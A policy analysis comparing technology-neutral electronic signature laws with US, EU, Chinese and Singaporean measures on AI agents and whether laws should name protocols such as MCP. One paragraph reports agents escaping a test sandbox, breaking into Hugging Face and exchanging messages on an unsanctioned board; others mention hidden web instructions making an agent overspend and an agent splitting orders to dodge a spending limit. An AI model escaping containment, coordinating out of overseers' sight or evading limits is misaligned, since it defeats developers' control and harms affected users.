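Legislators have named new technologies even where neutral statutes were already in force. In 2017 Arizona amended its version of UETA to cover blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. According to the Arizona Legislature's *Signatures and records secured through blockchain technology*, a signature secured this way "is considered to be in an electronic form". Svikhart concludes in *Blockchain's Big Hurdle* that E-SIGN probably does not override the amendment, because the amendment gives blockchain the same status as other methods, not greater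 status. However, Svikhart calls that conclusion "far from certain".

An equal-status clause has a different weakness, as it may add nothing. Slaw's *Blockchain Legislation* (2019), a column on a legal website, calls one such amendment "completely superfluous", since a blockchain signature is electronic anyway. It lists similar amendments in North Dakota, South Dakota, Nevada and Tennessee. The paper *UETA and Blockchain* (2022), in the library of NIGP, a body for public purchasing officials, warns that such amendments could undermine UETA. For example, a court might wonder why the legislature mentioned blockchain and left out other methods. A neutral law on agents that mentioned MCP for reassurance would carry the same small risk.

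### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's first signature law, Directive 1999/93/EC, set two levels of legal effect. Courts could not reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it was electronic. A stronger kind, which required a secure signing device and a certificate that met set conditions, had the same legal effect as a handwritten signature on paper. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 replaced the Directive in 2016 and kept this structure, calling the stronger kind a "qualified" signature. Member states must recognise each other's qualified signatures.

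Recital 27 of eIDAS states that the Regulation should be technology neutral and that people should be able to obtain its legal effects "by any technical means" that meets its requirements. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties. The binding articles are less open, because a qualified signature needs a certificate from a provider that public authorities supervise and a signing device that a designated body has certified. The law names no cryptographic algorithm, but it presupposes a system of keys and authorities very like Utah's.

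The table compares the effect of two signatures under the three models. In each case the restaurant's owner has agreed to buy saffron and the supplier wants to enforce the deal.

| Law | Name typed at the end of an email | Signature with a licensed or qualified certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Act | No special help; other law decides whether it counts | Valid, and presumed to be the key owner's |
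| UETA and E-SIGN | Electronic form is no reason to reject it, but the supplier must prove who sent it | Same rule, although the certificate may make proof easier |
| eIDAS | Admissible as evidence, with its weight left to the court | Equal to a handwritten signature throughout the EU |

The EU leaves technical detail to the Commission's implementing acts. Implementing Decision 2015/1506 listed formats that public bodies had to recognise if they accepted advanced signatures, a category just below qualified ones. The formats covered signatures on XML files, PDFs and other data, and the decision cited particular versions of their technical specifications. Public bodies also had to recognise other formats if the country of the signer's provider offered a suitable way to check them. For some other requirements, products that follow standards cited by the Commission are presumed to comply.

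The 2024 revision, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, goes further into protocols. It requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that lets people prove facts about themselves and sign documents. The first implementing acts, from November 2024, cited ISO/IEC 18013-5:2021, a standard for mobile driving licences that includes the messages between a phone and a nearby reader. They also cited version 1.1 of a data model for digital credentials from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. The W3C published version 2.0 less than six months later, in May 2025. The Commission's non-binding technical framework for wallets adds OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a protocol for presenting credentials over the internet.

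As with the AI Act, a neutral regulation leaves the technical details to be settled at a lower level. Here, someone has to choose a format so that a wallet from Portugal can work with a reader in Finland. The EU puts that choice in a document that the Commission can amend without reopening the Regulation, though its references can still become outdated quickly.

### What the European approach has achieved

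The Directive gave qualified signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones, but in a 2006 report the Commission found that people used them much less than expected. It attributed this partly to poor technical interoperability, which had produced "isolated islands" of applications whose certificates worked nowhere else. Most countries had followed the same Directive but made different technical choices under it.

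The Commission's 2021 evaluation of eIDAS found similar trouble with electronic identification, the part of the Regulation that lets people log in to public services abroad. Only 14 member states had notified an identification scheme for use across borders, and 14% of key public service providers accepted cross-border logins. A common legal rule gave people a right to recognition, but many services had not built the connections. These figures concern identity and not signatures, but they are relevant to agents because a shop that deals with a stranger's agent also needs to know whom it represents.

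Estonia did better because the state put signing keys on its compulsory identity card from 2002, much as Windley later proposed for Utah's driving licences. People already had the card and did not have to buy a certificate before signing. Who distributed the keys appears to explain the difference from Utah more than how the statute described them.

Estonia's experience also shows an advantage of leaving algorithms out of the law. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chip on about 750,000 of its ID cards that in principle allowed someone to work out private keys from public ones. The government suspended the affected certificates and moved cardholders to a different form of cryptography. This did not require an amendment to eIDAS, because the Regulation did not require the faulty method. Official lists of recommended algorithms can likewise change without a new signature law.

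EU member states must provide the wallets by late December 2026, and people must be able to use them to make qualified signatures free of charge for non-professional purposes. Free signatures remove one of the obstacles that held back Utah's certificates. No one will know whether the cited protocols also solve the problem of isolated systems until many people use the wallets across borders.

### How neutral wording has coped with AI agents

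UETA is an unusually direct test of how well a law's wording lasts because it has covered software agents since 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knows about it at the time.

The definition covers the restaurant's agent without change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats UETA as applying to AI agents that make purchases, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* begins its analysis of these agents' contracts with UETA and E-SIGN. A statute that named the leading automated ordering system of 1999 would be much less useful today.

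The reasoning behind the definition fits AI agents less well than the definition itself does. The official comment to UETA explains that a person's intention to make a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* points out that the comment's examples are stock systems that reorder when supplies run low, where anyone can find the intention in the program's rules. But the restaurant owner gave the AI agent only a budget and a goal, and the agent chose the supplier, the quantity and perhaps a substitute.

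UETA's drafters anticipated this in their comment, which refers to future systems with "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically" and leaves it to courts to adapt the law. UETA also lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, but that rule does not clearly help an owner whose own agent orders ten times the intended amount of saffron. The neutral wording still settles whether the contract can exist, but not who bears the cost of the agent's error.

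The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) followed a similar path in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national laws. Its test for a signature is whether the method identifies the person, indicates approval and is reliable enough for the purpose. In a 2024 paper, UNCITRAL notes that its texts have supported electronic contracting for almost 30 years. UNCITRAL (2026) describes work to combine these texts, including the 1996 law, into one.

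The old texts were not enough by themselves, however, and in July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a separate Model Law on Automated Contracting. It confirms that a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed the automated system's actions, and it sets rules for deciding whose actions they are. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If the restaurant's agent ordered a tonne of saffron, for example, the supplier might have trouble enforcing the sale.

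UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, four months before Anthropic released MCP, and did not require a particular method. UNCITRAL needed new rules because software had begun to make decisions that its users did not foresee, and naming a protocol in the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce would not have supplied those rules. The 1996 law is good evidence that neutral wording can last for decades on whether a transaction is valid, but responsibility for an agent's conduct needed further legislation.

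### Where the comparison with agents holds and where it fails

A signature and a grant of authority to an agent are both evidence that a particular person agreed to something, and both become dangerous if a thief gets the secret behind them. The old arguments about lost keys apply almost unchanged to stolen tokens. If a law presumed that every order bearing the restaurant's token came from its owner, the owner would need a realistic way to show that the token had been stolen, and probably a limit on losses like the one for credit cards.

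An agent's work differs from a signature in how it can be checked. A person signs a document once, and a court can examine that signature years later without help from the original website. The saffron order took several steps, and the evidence is spread across several businesses. Each step can be genuine even if the order as a whole goes beyond what the owner allowed. For example, valid signatures on every message would not reveal that the agent had split a $500 purchase into three orders to stay under the $200 limit.

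Revocation also works differently. Revoking a signing certificate normally leaves contracts already signed in force and only warns people not to trust later signatures. An owner who tells an agent to stop wants to interrupt tasks in progress, possibly on other companies' systems, which must be able to receive and process the instruction. Legislators can leave the choice of signature format to the parties because people can often use another format or paper instead, but an agent cannot withdraw a task from a system that does not recognise its message.

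UETA and E-SIGN also differ from laws that would regulate AI agents because they removed an obstacle. Older rules had required paper and ink, and people could benefit from the change without doing anything new. A duty to identify agents or keep logs requires companies to do work they might prefer to avoid, and if the duty is unclear, a company could exploit that to do very little. The success of neutral wording in the signature laws therefore gives limited reassurance that it would work for these duties.

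MCP is also already in wide use, whereas Utah legislated for a certificate market that did not yet exist. A law that named MCP would therefore be much less likely to go unused than Utah's, but more likely to keep people on MCP after they would otherwise have left.

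## How current bills and policies on AI agents treat protocols

None of the main government laws and policies on AI agents so far requires operators to use MCP or A2A. China has gone furthest towards naming a protocol, but it chose a Chinese one and has not yet made it compulsory.

Two American bills deal directly with AI agents. Senator Mark Warner released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed on 3 September with the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin, 2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and neither looks likely to pass. According to the Senate's record, S. 5051 has no co-sponsors and has not moved beyond referral to the Commerce Committee, and Sabin reported that AI bills had made little progress this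 session. The drafts still matter because sponsors can reintroduce bills, as Warner did with the ACCESS Act, an earlier bill on access to platforms that he introduced in 2019 and again in 2025.

The table compares these bills with the main policies elsewhere, using the ladder that runs from stating only an outcome to naming a specific version of a protocol. A text's place on the ladder shows how precisely it describes the technology, not how much legal force it has. A bill written in general terms can carry heavy fines, while a policy that names a protocol may have no penalty for ignoring it.

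| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Nearest step on the ladder | Must anyone use a named protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Bill in a Senate committee | Agents that act in a "scope-limited, and revocable manner" | Function, with a listed option for certified agents | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill in the House | NIST standards on agent inventories, identity and tamper-proof logs | Required property | No |
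| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way | Work on standards and open protocols, with MCP as one candidate | None, because it creates no duty | No |
| China's Opinions and GB/Z 185-2026 | Policy and technical guidance | Use of the Agent Interconnection Protocol | Named protocol | Not yet |
| EU AI Act | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | "Automatic recording of events" and human oversight | Function | No |
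| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Published, voluntary | Limits on agents and human accountability | Function | No |

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let users of a large online platform appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change settings there on the same terms as the users. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents and could not give its own agent better access than a rival's. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The restaurant owner could therefore send an agent to a national online marketplace, but the saffron wholesaler would not have to give the agent access.

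Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* cites the Carterfone decision of 1968 as the precedent for this kind of access. In that decision, the Federal Communications Commission required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own devices to the network. The bill similarly creates a right to connect without specifying a protocol.

The U.S. Senate draft also describes agents' duties in general terms. An agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically allowed that. The restaurant's agent would therefore need the owner's specific permission to hire an outside purchasing agent to place an order on the marketplace, whether the two agents communicated over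 A2A or by email.

The draft requires the agent to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request. This rule is on the function step of the ladder because it allows any form of record. It does not require records that reveal later changes, so a case against a provider that quietly edited its log would have to rest on another duty, such as the duty of care.

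The draft leaves the details of identity and revocation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC would have 180 days to write rules that let platforms verify an agent's request and let users easily withdraw permission. The rules must include a way to pass a withdrawal to the platform "promptly", but the draft sets no specific time limit.

Each platform would also set its own privacy and security standards for agents and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. An agent that worked on ten platforms might have to satisfy ten sets of standards. Europe's first law on electronic signatures had a similar problem because countries made incompatible choices. Warner would address this by having NIST point everyone towards common protocols.

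### The definition of "open protocol"

The draft defines an open protocol as a publicly available technical standard that is free from licensing fees and patent restrictions. MCP and A2A easily meet the fee condition because developers can already use them without paying. The patent condition is harder to confirm because a company outside either project could hold a patent that covers part of the protocol.

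The other conditions are harder for MCP and A2A to meet. An open protocol must enable data exchange "between large online platforms" and must govern how those platforms communicate "with each other". MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects agents to other agents. Read literally, the definition covers data sent between two social networks when a user moves from one to the other, but not data sent between a shopping agent and a shop.

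On a generous reading, the draft's definition could cover MCP. The draft counts providers of AI services among online providers, so an AI company with more than 50 million American customers could itself be a large platform. If that company's agent used MCP to buy from a large marketplace, MCP would govern how two large platforms communicate. But whether MCP met the definition would then depend on the size of the companies at each end, which makes little sense in a bill meant for newcomers. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) promises that agent startups will be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies.

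The instruction to NIST also supports the wider meaning. NIST must identify open protocols that make online services "more accessible to custodial user agents", which it could hardly do with protocols that agents do not use, so a court would probably read the definition broadly. But if no suitable open protocols exist, NIST must write model standards of its own. If its lawyers read the definition literally, they could conclude that MCP and A2A do not qualify and that the agency has to start from scratch, although federal policy under Circular A-119 generally prefers using existing standards. Drafters could avoid the question by defining an open protocol as one that connects large platforms with agents or with each other.

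### Whether anyone would have to use NIST's choices

The bill would give NIST 180 days from enactment to identify the protocols. NIST's list would cover messaging, social media, shopping, personal finance and AI, plus a category called verifiable delegation. That category covers all four functions that matter to lawmakers: limited and revocable credentials, proof of an agent's identity, real-time revocation, and auditable records. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm that analysed the bill as introduced, suggests that NIST might draw on work at the IETF, the IEEE and the Internet Identity Workshop.

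The June draft does not require anyone to use the protocols that NIST identifies. A platform could build a private interface instead, as long as the interface gave agents fair access. Warner's summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* describes the aim as "consensus-based standards", which fits a list that companies adopt voluntarily.

His earlier bill, the *ACCESS Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), gave companies more reason to adopt a NIST standard. NIST would write model standards for connecting communications platforms, and a platform that connected through one would be presumed to offer fair access unless someone proved otherwise. The AI AGENT draft omits this rebuttable presumption, so a marketplace that adopted NIST's chosen protocol would start in the same legal position as one that did not.

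The AI AGENT draft has a presumption too, but it protects the companies that provide agents. The draft would let the FTC recognise independent bodies that publish standards of "conduct, governance, and technical practices" and check agents against them. The law would presume that an agent certified by one of these bodies meets its duties to its user, such as protecting data and keeping records. The presumption would not cover the FTC's separate rules on verifying requests and revoking permission.

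The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says that certification is partly meant "to foster common standards". A certifier could require MCP, or one version of it, among its technical practices. Other certifiers could choose differently and uncertified agents could still register, so MCP would be a listed option, on lists kept by private bodies. The draft bars any certifier that a single platform or agent provider owns or mainly funds, but not one that several large companies fund together, so a group of established firms could end up setting the technical test for their competitors.

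NIST's list could also gain legal force through the FTC, which must write regulations within a year of enactment and could refer to the list in them. But the FTC's rules on identity and revocation are due on the same day as NIST's list, so the commission would have to write them before it could rely on the finished list.

Penalties might push companies toward particular protocols more than any of these clauses do. The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its own rules and count each affected user separately, so a platform with 50 million customers could face millions of violations. That gives the platform a strong reason to copy whatever a federal agency has endorsed, which is easier to defend than its own design. NIST's choices could then become the normal way to comply even though the law never requires them.

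### Agents that use the ordinary website

An agent can call an online shop's interface for programs, such as an MCP server, or it can operate a web browser, reading pages and clicking buttons as its user would. If it browses in the user's logged-in session, the shop receives what look like ordinary clicks from a known customer and no agent protocol messages.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the AI AGENT Act assumes agents will reach a platform through a separate interface and does not address agents that get in another way. Under the bill, the platform uses that interface to check agents, apply security rules and block them. The bill names no protocol and treats MCP, A2A and private interfaces alike, but it still amounts to a choice of technology because its provisions work only for agents that come through an interface.

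Under the draft, a provider must register with the FTC before its agent uses one of the required interfaces. A provider whose agent works only through the browser could argue that it need not register. The agent might still count as a custodial user agent, because the draft defines the term by the user's permission rather than by how the agent connects, and it would then owe its user the duties of care and record keeping. But the platform would have no registration to check and no simple way to tell the agent from the customer.

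The draft also leaves open whether a platform could ban browser agents once it had built the separate interface. A platform would argue that agents now have their own interface, while an agent provider might cite the clause against changes to "an interface or terms of use" that unreasonably deny agents access. The answer matters most to small developers, because a browser agent works on any site without waiting for the site's owner to build a separate interface.

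A law that named MCP would leave the same gap. If a statute required agents to identify themselves through MCP, a regulator would have to show that it obliged the browser agent, which sends no MCP messages, to start sending them. A functional rule, such as "An agent must identify itself to any service on which it acts for a user", would close the gap more easily because it would apply to both methods, but someone would still have to work out how an agent in a browser identifies itself.

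### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require NIST, within a year of enactment, to write standards, guidelines and best practices for finding, checking and controlling agents inside an organisation's own network. An employee might switch on such an agent, or a supplier might include one in its software, without the organisation ever knowing.

Sabin writes that the standards would cover a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", ways to verify what agents do, and tamper-proof logs. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, organisations should also be able to verify who built and operates each agent without relying on "just a vendor's word". The bill specifies the properties a system must have and leaves the methods to NIST. Its requirements for records are stricter than those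 in the AI AGENT draft, which would accept a plain log.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would push federal contractors to meet them when they bid for new work, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would help civilian agencies apply them. Government purchasing can also spread a standard to the private sector, because a software company that sells to both public and private customers may not want to maintain two products.

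In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares the bill to a driver's licence for every agent in the country, but the bill's text doesn't go that far. A driver's licence works because the state issues it in one format and makes drivers carry it, whereas most companies could ignore NIST's standards. To match the comparison, the bill would need to set a common format for agent identity and require its use, which would make it much more prescriptive.

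The incident that prompted the bill shows the limits of any rule about protocols. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a follow-up investigation that found more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. A law requiring A2A would have made that channel unlawful, but the agents had already gone beyond the limits their developer had set. An inventory and an independent log would have been more likely to reveal them, which supports the bill's emphasis on detection.

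The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which both sell services based on internet domain names. These companies could gain from the standards because domain names are one possible basis for identifying agents. That is a reason for NIST to keep several identification methods open, though it does not count against the bill.

### NIST's initiative

Both bills would give new tasks to an agency that has already started similar work. According to National Law Review, the AI Agent Standards Initiative will likely coordinate industry rather than issue mandates, and its non-binding guidance will likely become a de facto standard. The identity draft by Booth and colleagues, which lists MCP as a candidate, also creates no obligation.

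The AI AGENT Act would require more of NIST than the agency has planned. The first phase of the identity project leaves out agents from untrusted sources, but the bill would require large platforms to open their interfaces to agents from companies they have never dealt with. NIST would have 180 days to identify protocols for handling such agents. Because MCP's authorisation still relies on a person at a browser, NIST might have to publish a model standard for authorisation or endorse a protocol that is not ready.

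### China's policy of naming a protocol

China's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, by contrast, promote the Agent Interconnection Protocol by name. China also has seven-part technical guidance on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. One part sets out an identity code for agents, and the stated plan is to make that part mandatory after pilots.

In China, opinions of this kind are policy documents that direct ministries and local governments, and a company does not break the law merely by choosing another protocol. Chinese national standards can be mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance documents (GB/Z), which carry the least weight. An operator in Shanghai can therefore still connect its agents through MCP. Promotion can still have practical effects, because state-owned companies and local governments often treat a central policy as a reason to buy what it recommends.

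A mandatory identity code would be different, because China's Standardization Law forbids companies to produce, sell, import or provide goods and services that do not meet a mandatory standard. The code would sit near the bottom of the ladder, because standards carry their year of publication and operators would have to follow a particular edition.

American and European lawmakers could consider two features of the plan separately from China's political system. It sensibly starts with guidance, moves to pilots, and imposes a mandate only if those stages go well. Utah did the reverse with its signature law. The planned mandate is also narrow. It covers how agents are identified and would not by itself fix how they exchange messages, call tools or take payment. An identity code's format can stay the same while the protocols around it change.

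Identity is also the function for which a shared format is most useful, because a shop can accept several kinds of payment but cannot recognise a stranger's agent from a code it cannot read. The main objection is privacy. If an agent had to use the same code on every service, whoever runs the register could connect a person's purchases, messages and searches. A democracy that adopted such a code would need strict rules on who may look it up, which the technical standard could not supply.

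China's choice could also divide the market. Developers outside China have mostly adopted MCP and A2A, so companies that operate both inside and outside China may have to support two sets of protocols or build a translator between them. The cost will depend on how much of GB/Z 185-2026 becomes compulsory. An identity code would probably be cheap to add to an existing agent, but a complete messaging protocol would not.

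### The EU AI Act and its late standards

The EU's AI Act does not mention AI agents as a category. Its definition of an AI system covers software that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents, but most of the duties that would be useful for agents apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The restaurant's agent falls outside the list when it buys saffron, but if it screened job applications from cooks, its provider would owe the high-risk duties.

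High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, and companies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The recording requirement is functional, and in most cases the Act does not prescribe what a log entry should contain. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the time of each use and the database that the system searched. Legislators evidently felt able to be specific where they had a particular use in mind.

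The other duties are just as general. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which includes resisting inputs designed to make the model err. This neutral wording predates the spread of agents, yet it can cover hidden instructions on a web page meant to make an agent overspend.

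The stop button suits a single system with a person watching it. It works less well for an agent that has started tasks on other companies' systems, because stopping the agent does not necessarily stop those tasks. The Act regulates the provider and the user of a system, but it does not require those other companies to accept and carry out an instruction to stop.

The Act's rule on disclosure has a similar gap. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule protects people, so it does not require the restaurant's agent to identify itself to the supplier's agent. It may also not require disclosure when an agent fills in a web form with nobody on the other side.

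The technical detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management reached public comment only in October 2025, and the committees then aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

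Changes to the law in 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. The main official reason was the missing standards, although many companies also wanted more time because of the cost. Legislators judged that they could not fairly enforce general duties before someone had written down how to meet them.

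The delay to the EU AI Act is the strongest recent evidence against leaving all the detail for later. The Act's text has adapted reasonably well, as Ojanen's study suggests for its definition of AI, but a duty that starts 16 months late gives no protection in the meantime. The European Commission could have written "common specifications" itself, a power the Act gives it when standards are missing or inadequate, but that would have taken staff and technical knowledge that the standards bodies were supposed to provide.

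Naming MCP would not have solved this problem, because the late standards cover matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy, for which MCP sets no rules. The original request to the standards bodies did not cover agent protocols either. When the standards arrive, a provider of a recruitment agent will have a recognised way to keep logs inside its own system, but probably not one to join those logs with the records of the other companies the agent dealt with.

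### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help users behave responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws, such as those on personal data, still apply to what an agent does.

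This voluntary document sits at the function step of the ladder, like the AI Act, but its legal force is much weaker. Officials can therefore revise it as soon as they learn something new, without a vote in parliament or a long period for companies to adapt, and they lose little if early advice proves wrong.

The framework mainly affects companies that are already careful. A responsible restaurant chain would decide in advance which purchases its agent may make alone and which need a manager's approval, and could implement those rules with MCP, A2A or neither. The framework would not penalize a careless competitor that gave its agent an unlimited budget. Customers, insurers and banks could fill some of this gap by asking for the framework's controls in their contracts, but they would need a way to check that the controls exist.

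## The lock-in argument against naming a protocol

The main economic argument against making operators use MCP is lock-in, a state in which leaving a technology costs so much that people keep it although a better one exists. The argument has four premises:

1. A better protocol is likely to appear.
2. Without the law, users would move to it.
3. The law raises the cost of moving.
4. Legislators or regulators will not change the law in time.

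If any of these is false, the law does little harm of this kind. For example, users who would never have left the old protocol lose nothing when a law requires them to keep using it.

A better version of MCP is almost certain to appear, since the maintainers have already planned the next one. A better rival is possible but harder to predict. A law that names one version is therefore more likely to lock in outdated technology than a law that names MCP in general.

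### Network effects and switching costs

A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. The saffron wholesaler gains nothing from an MCP server if no customer's agent uses MCP. Leaving a protocol also costs money, because a business has to rewrite its software and retest every connection. Together, the network effect and these switching costs can keep everyone on a protocol that nobody would choose if starting afresh.

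Suppose 100 businesses order from each other through agents. The old protocol earns each business $10 a year for every other business that business can reach through it. A newer protocol would earn $15, because fewer orders fail. Running either one costs $500 a year, and switching to the new one costs a one-time $300.

| What all 100 businesses run | Earned from 99 connections | Running costs | Left each year |
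|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | $990 | $500 | $490 |
| New protocol only | $1,485 | $500 | $985 |
| Both, because the law requires the old one | $1,485 | $1,000 | $485 |

If all 100 businesses moved, each would gain $495 a year and recover the $300 in the first year. But a business that moves alone reaches nobody. Moving pays off in its first year only if at least 52 of the others have already moved, so each business may wait for the others to go first. A trade association could end the waiting by getting 60 members to move together, because the other 40 would then earn more by following.

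A law that requires every business to keep the old protocol rules out this solution. Businesses could still add the new protocol, but each would pay to run both, and the new one would bring in only $5 more per connection. Even if all 100 added it, each would have $485 left instead of $490, so they would have no reason to add it.

The result depends on the cost of running a second protocol. If that cost were $200 a year, each business would have $785 left after everyone added the new protocol, and the law would waste money without preventing the improvement. The result also depends on how the duty is worded. A duty to accept orders through MCP lets a business offer something better alongside it, but the clause that required operators to obtain authority by MCP's own procedure would not allow this.

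### How governments backed OSI and dropped it

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers could not easily exchange data, and two sets of protocols were meant to fix this. The US Defense Department funded the research that produced TCP/IP, which became the only protocol on the department's research network on 1 January 1983. The other set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), came from ISO and the international body for telephone administrations. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, national telephone administrations, and manufacturers including IBM and DEC backed OSI.

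The US government turned its preference for OSI into a purchasing rule by issuing a set of OSI protocols, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), as a federal standard, FIPS 146. According to *GOSIP Overview* (1991), the government adopted the standard on 15 February 1989 and began to enforce it on 15 August 1990. It was compulsory for new networking products and major upgrades. NIST's revised edition of the standard said that GOSIP "shall be used" when agencies bought products that did the same job as the GOSIP protocols, and its stated aims included the development of commercial products compatible with OSI.

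European governments had a similar policy. Under a Council decision of December 1986, member states were to refer to European and international standards when they bought information technology, and the leading international standards for networks were OSI's.

OSI's committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working software. They also had to reconcile the interests of many national delegations, and the resulting texts were so complex that manufacturers struggled to make compatible products. The IETF, which maintained TCP/IP, expected proposals to come with working implementations. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees designing OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 then made TCP/IP too widely used for OSI to displace.

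A federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs, and in September 1994 NIST proposed to end the requirement. NIST made the change in May 1995, almost five years after enforcement began, through its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). Agencies could then choose among open, voluntary standards, including those from the IETF. NIST also dropped its goal of encouraging OSI products.

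The notice doesn't include a figure for what agencies had spent on OSI by then. Some of that money, and some of what manufacturers spent to meet the rule, was probably wasted. But the rule did not lock the country into OSI. It covered only federal purchases, and universities and private companies kept adopting TCP/IP. It also let agencies keep their existing networks until they replaced or substantially upgraded them.

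GOSIP is good evidence that governments can choose badly and take years to admit it, but weak evidence that a legal mandate locks users in. TCP/IP was already in wide use when the rule took effect, so the government failed to move people onto OSI. A law that required every network operator to use OSI might have done much more damage.

Web security still relies on X.509, a certificate format that outlived the rest of OSI and that Utah's signature law mentioned in 1995. Legislators may have better luck naming a small component than a whole set of protocols, although choosing a lasting format did not save Utah's law.

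### The American rule on car chargers

In 2021 Congress set aside $5 billion for a national network of electric car chargers. The statute required "non-proprietary charging connectors that meet applicable industry safety standards" but named no plug, and it left the details to the Federal Highway Administration. The agency's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements*, published on 28 February 2023, required every fast-charging port that the programme paid for to have a permanently attached Combined Charging System (CCS) plug.

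The choice looked safe because most carmakers other than Tesla used CCS, and the agency found that commenters "overwhelmingly supported" it. A few preferred Tesla's plug, which was easier to handle, but Tesla's products were mostly proprietary. Other commenters warned that allowing proprietary plugs would split the market. In November 2022 Tesla had opened its design to other companies under the name North American Charging Standard (NACS), so the agency let stations add it alongside the CCS plug.

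The rule took effect on 30 March 2023. Ford announced on 25 May that it would adopt Tesla's design, and General Motors followed on 8 June. In December the engineering body SAE published the design as J3400, which, according to the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *SAE J3400 Charging Connector*, ensures that any supplier can make or use it. In an April 2024 letter also signed by Ford, General Motors and Tesla, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) said that "almost 100%" of the electric car market planned to switch. The signatories wanted the rule changed, but the letter's list of companies supports the claim.

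In March 2024 the Federal Highway Administration asked, in its *Request for Information on the J3400 Connector*, whether a standard could specify the level of service a charger must provide and the types of vehicles it must support without naming a connector. The carmakers replied that stations should be free to install CCS, J3400 or both. They called this technology neutral, although their proposed wording named both plugs. They also warned that even a quick amendment would not affect new chargers before late 2025, because states would have to rewrite their calls for bids and a station takes at least nine months to build.

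The agency revised its guidance in August 2025 but did not amend the connector rule. Climate Solutions Law, a blog from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that most commenters thought the rule no longer fitted the market. Even CharIN, the association that promotes CCS, asked the agency to recognise J3400. In August 2026 the eCFR (2023), the official online edition of federal regulations, still contained only the original text of the rule.

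The rule probably did little harm. *Implementation of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that about 183 of the country's roughly 80,000 public stations had opened with money from the main programme by June 2026. The number is low partly because the Trump administration froze the programme for six months in 2025, so the rule had less chance to do harm than expected. Station owners who want to serve the newer cars pay for two plugs on a port instead of one. *$41M could bring 40 new EV fast-charging sites to Minnesota* (Lewis, 2026) describes the state's latest round of funding, which offers $41.2 million for up to 40 sites with both plugs.

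The rule also helped people who had already bought cars with CCS sockets, because they could use the new stations without an adapter. The switch to J3400 still continued, since the rule applied only to subsidised stations and allowed a second plug. This case resembles the version of the numerical example in which a second protocol is cheap.

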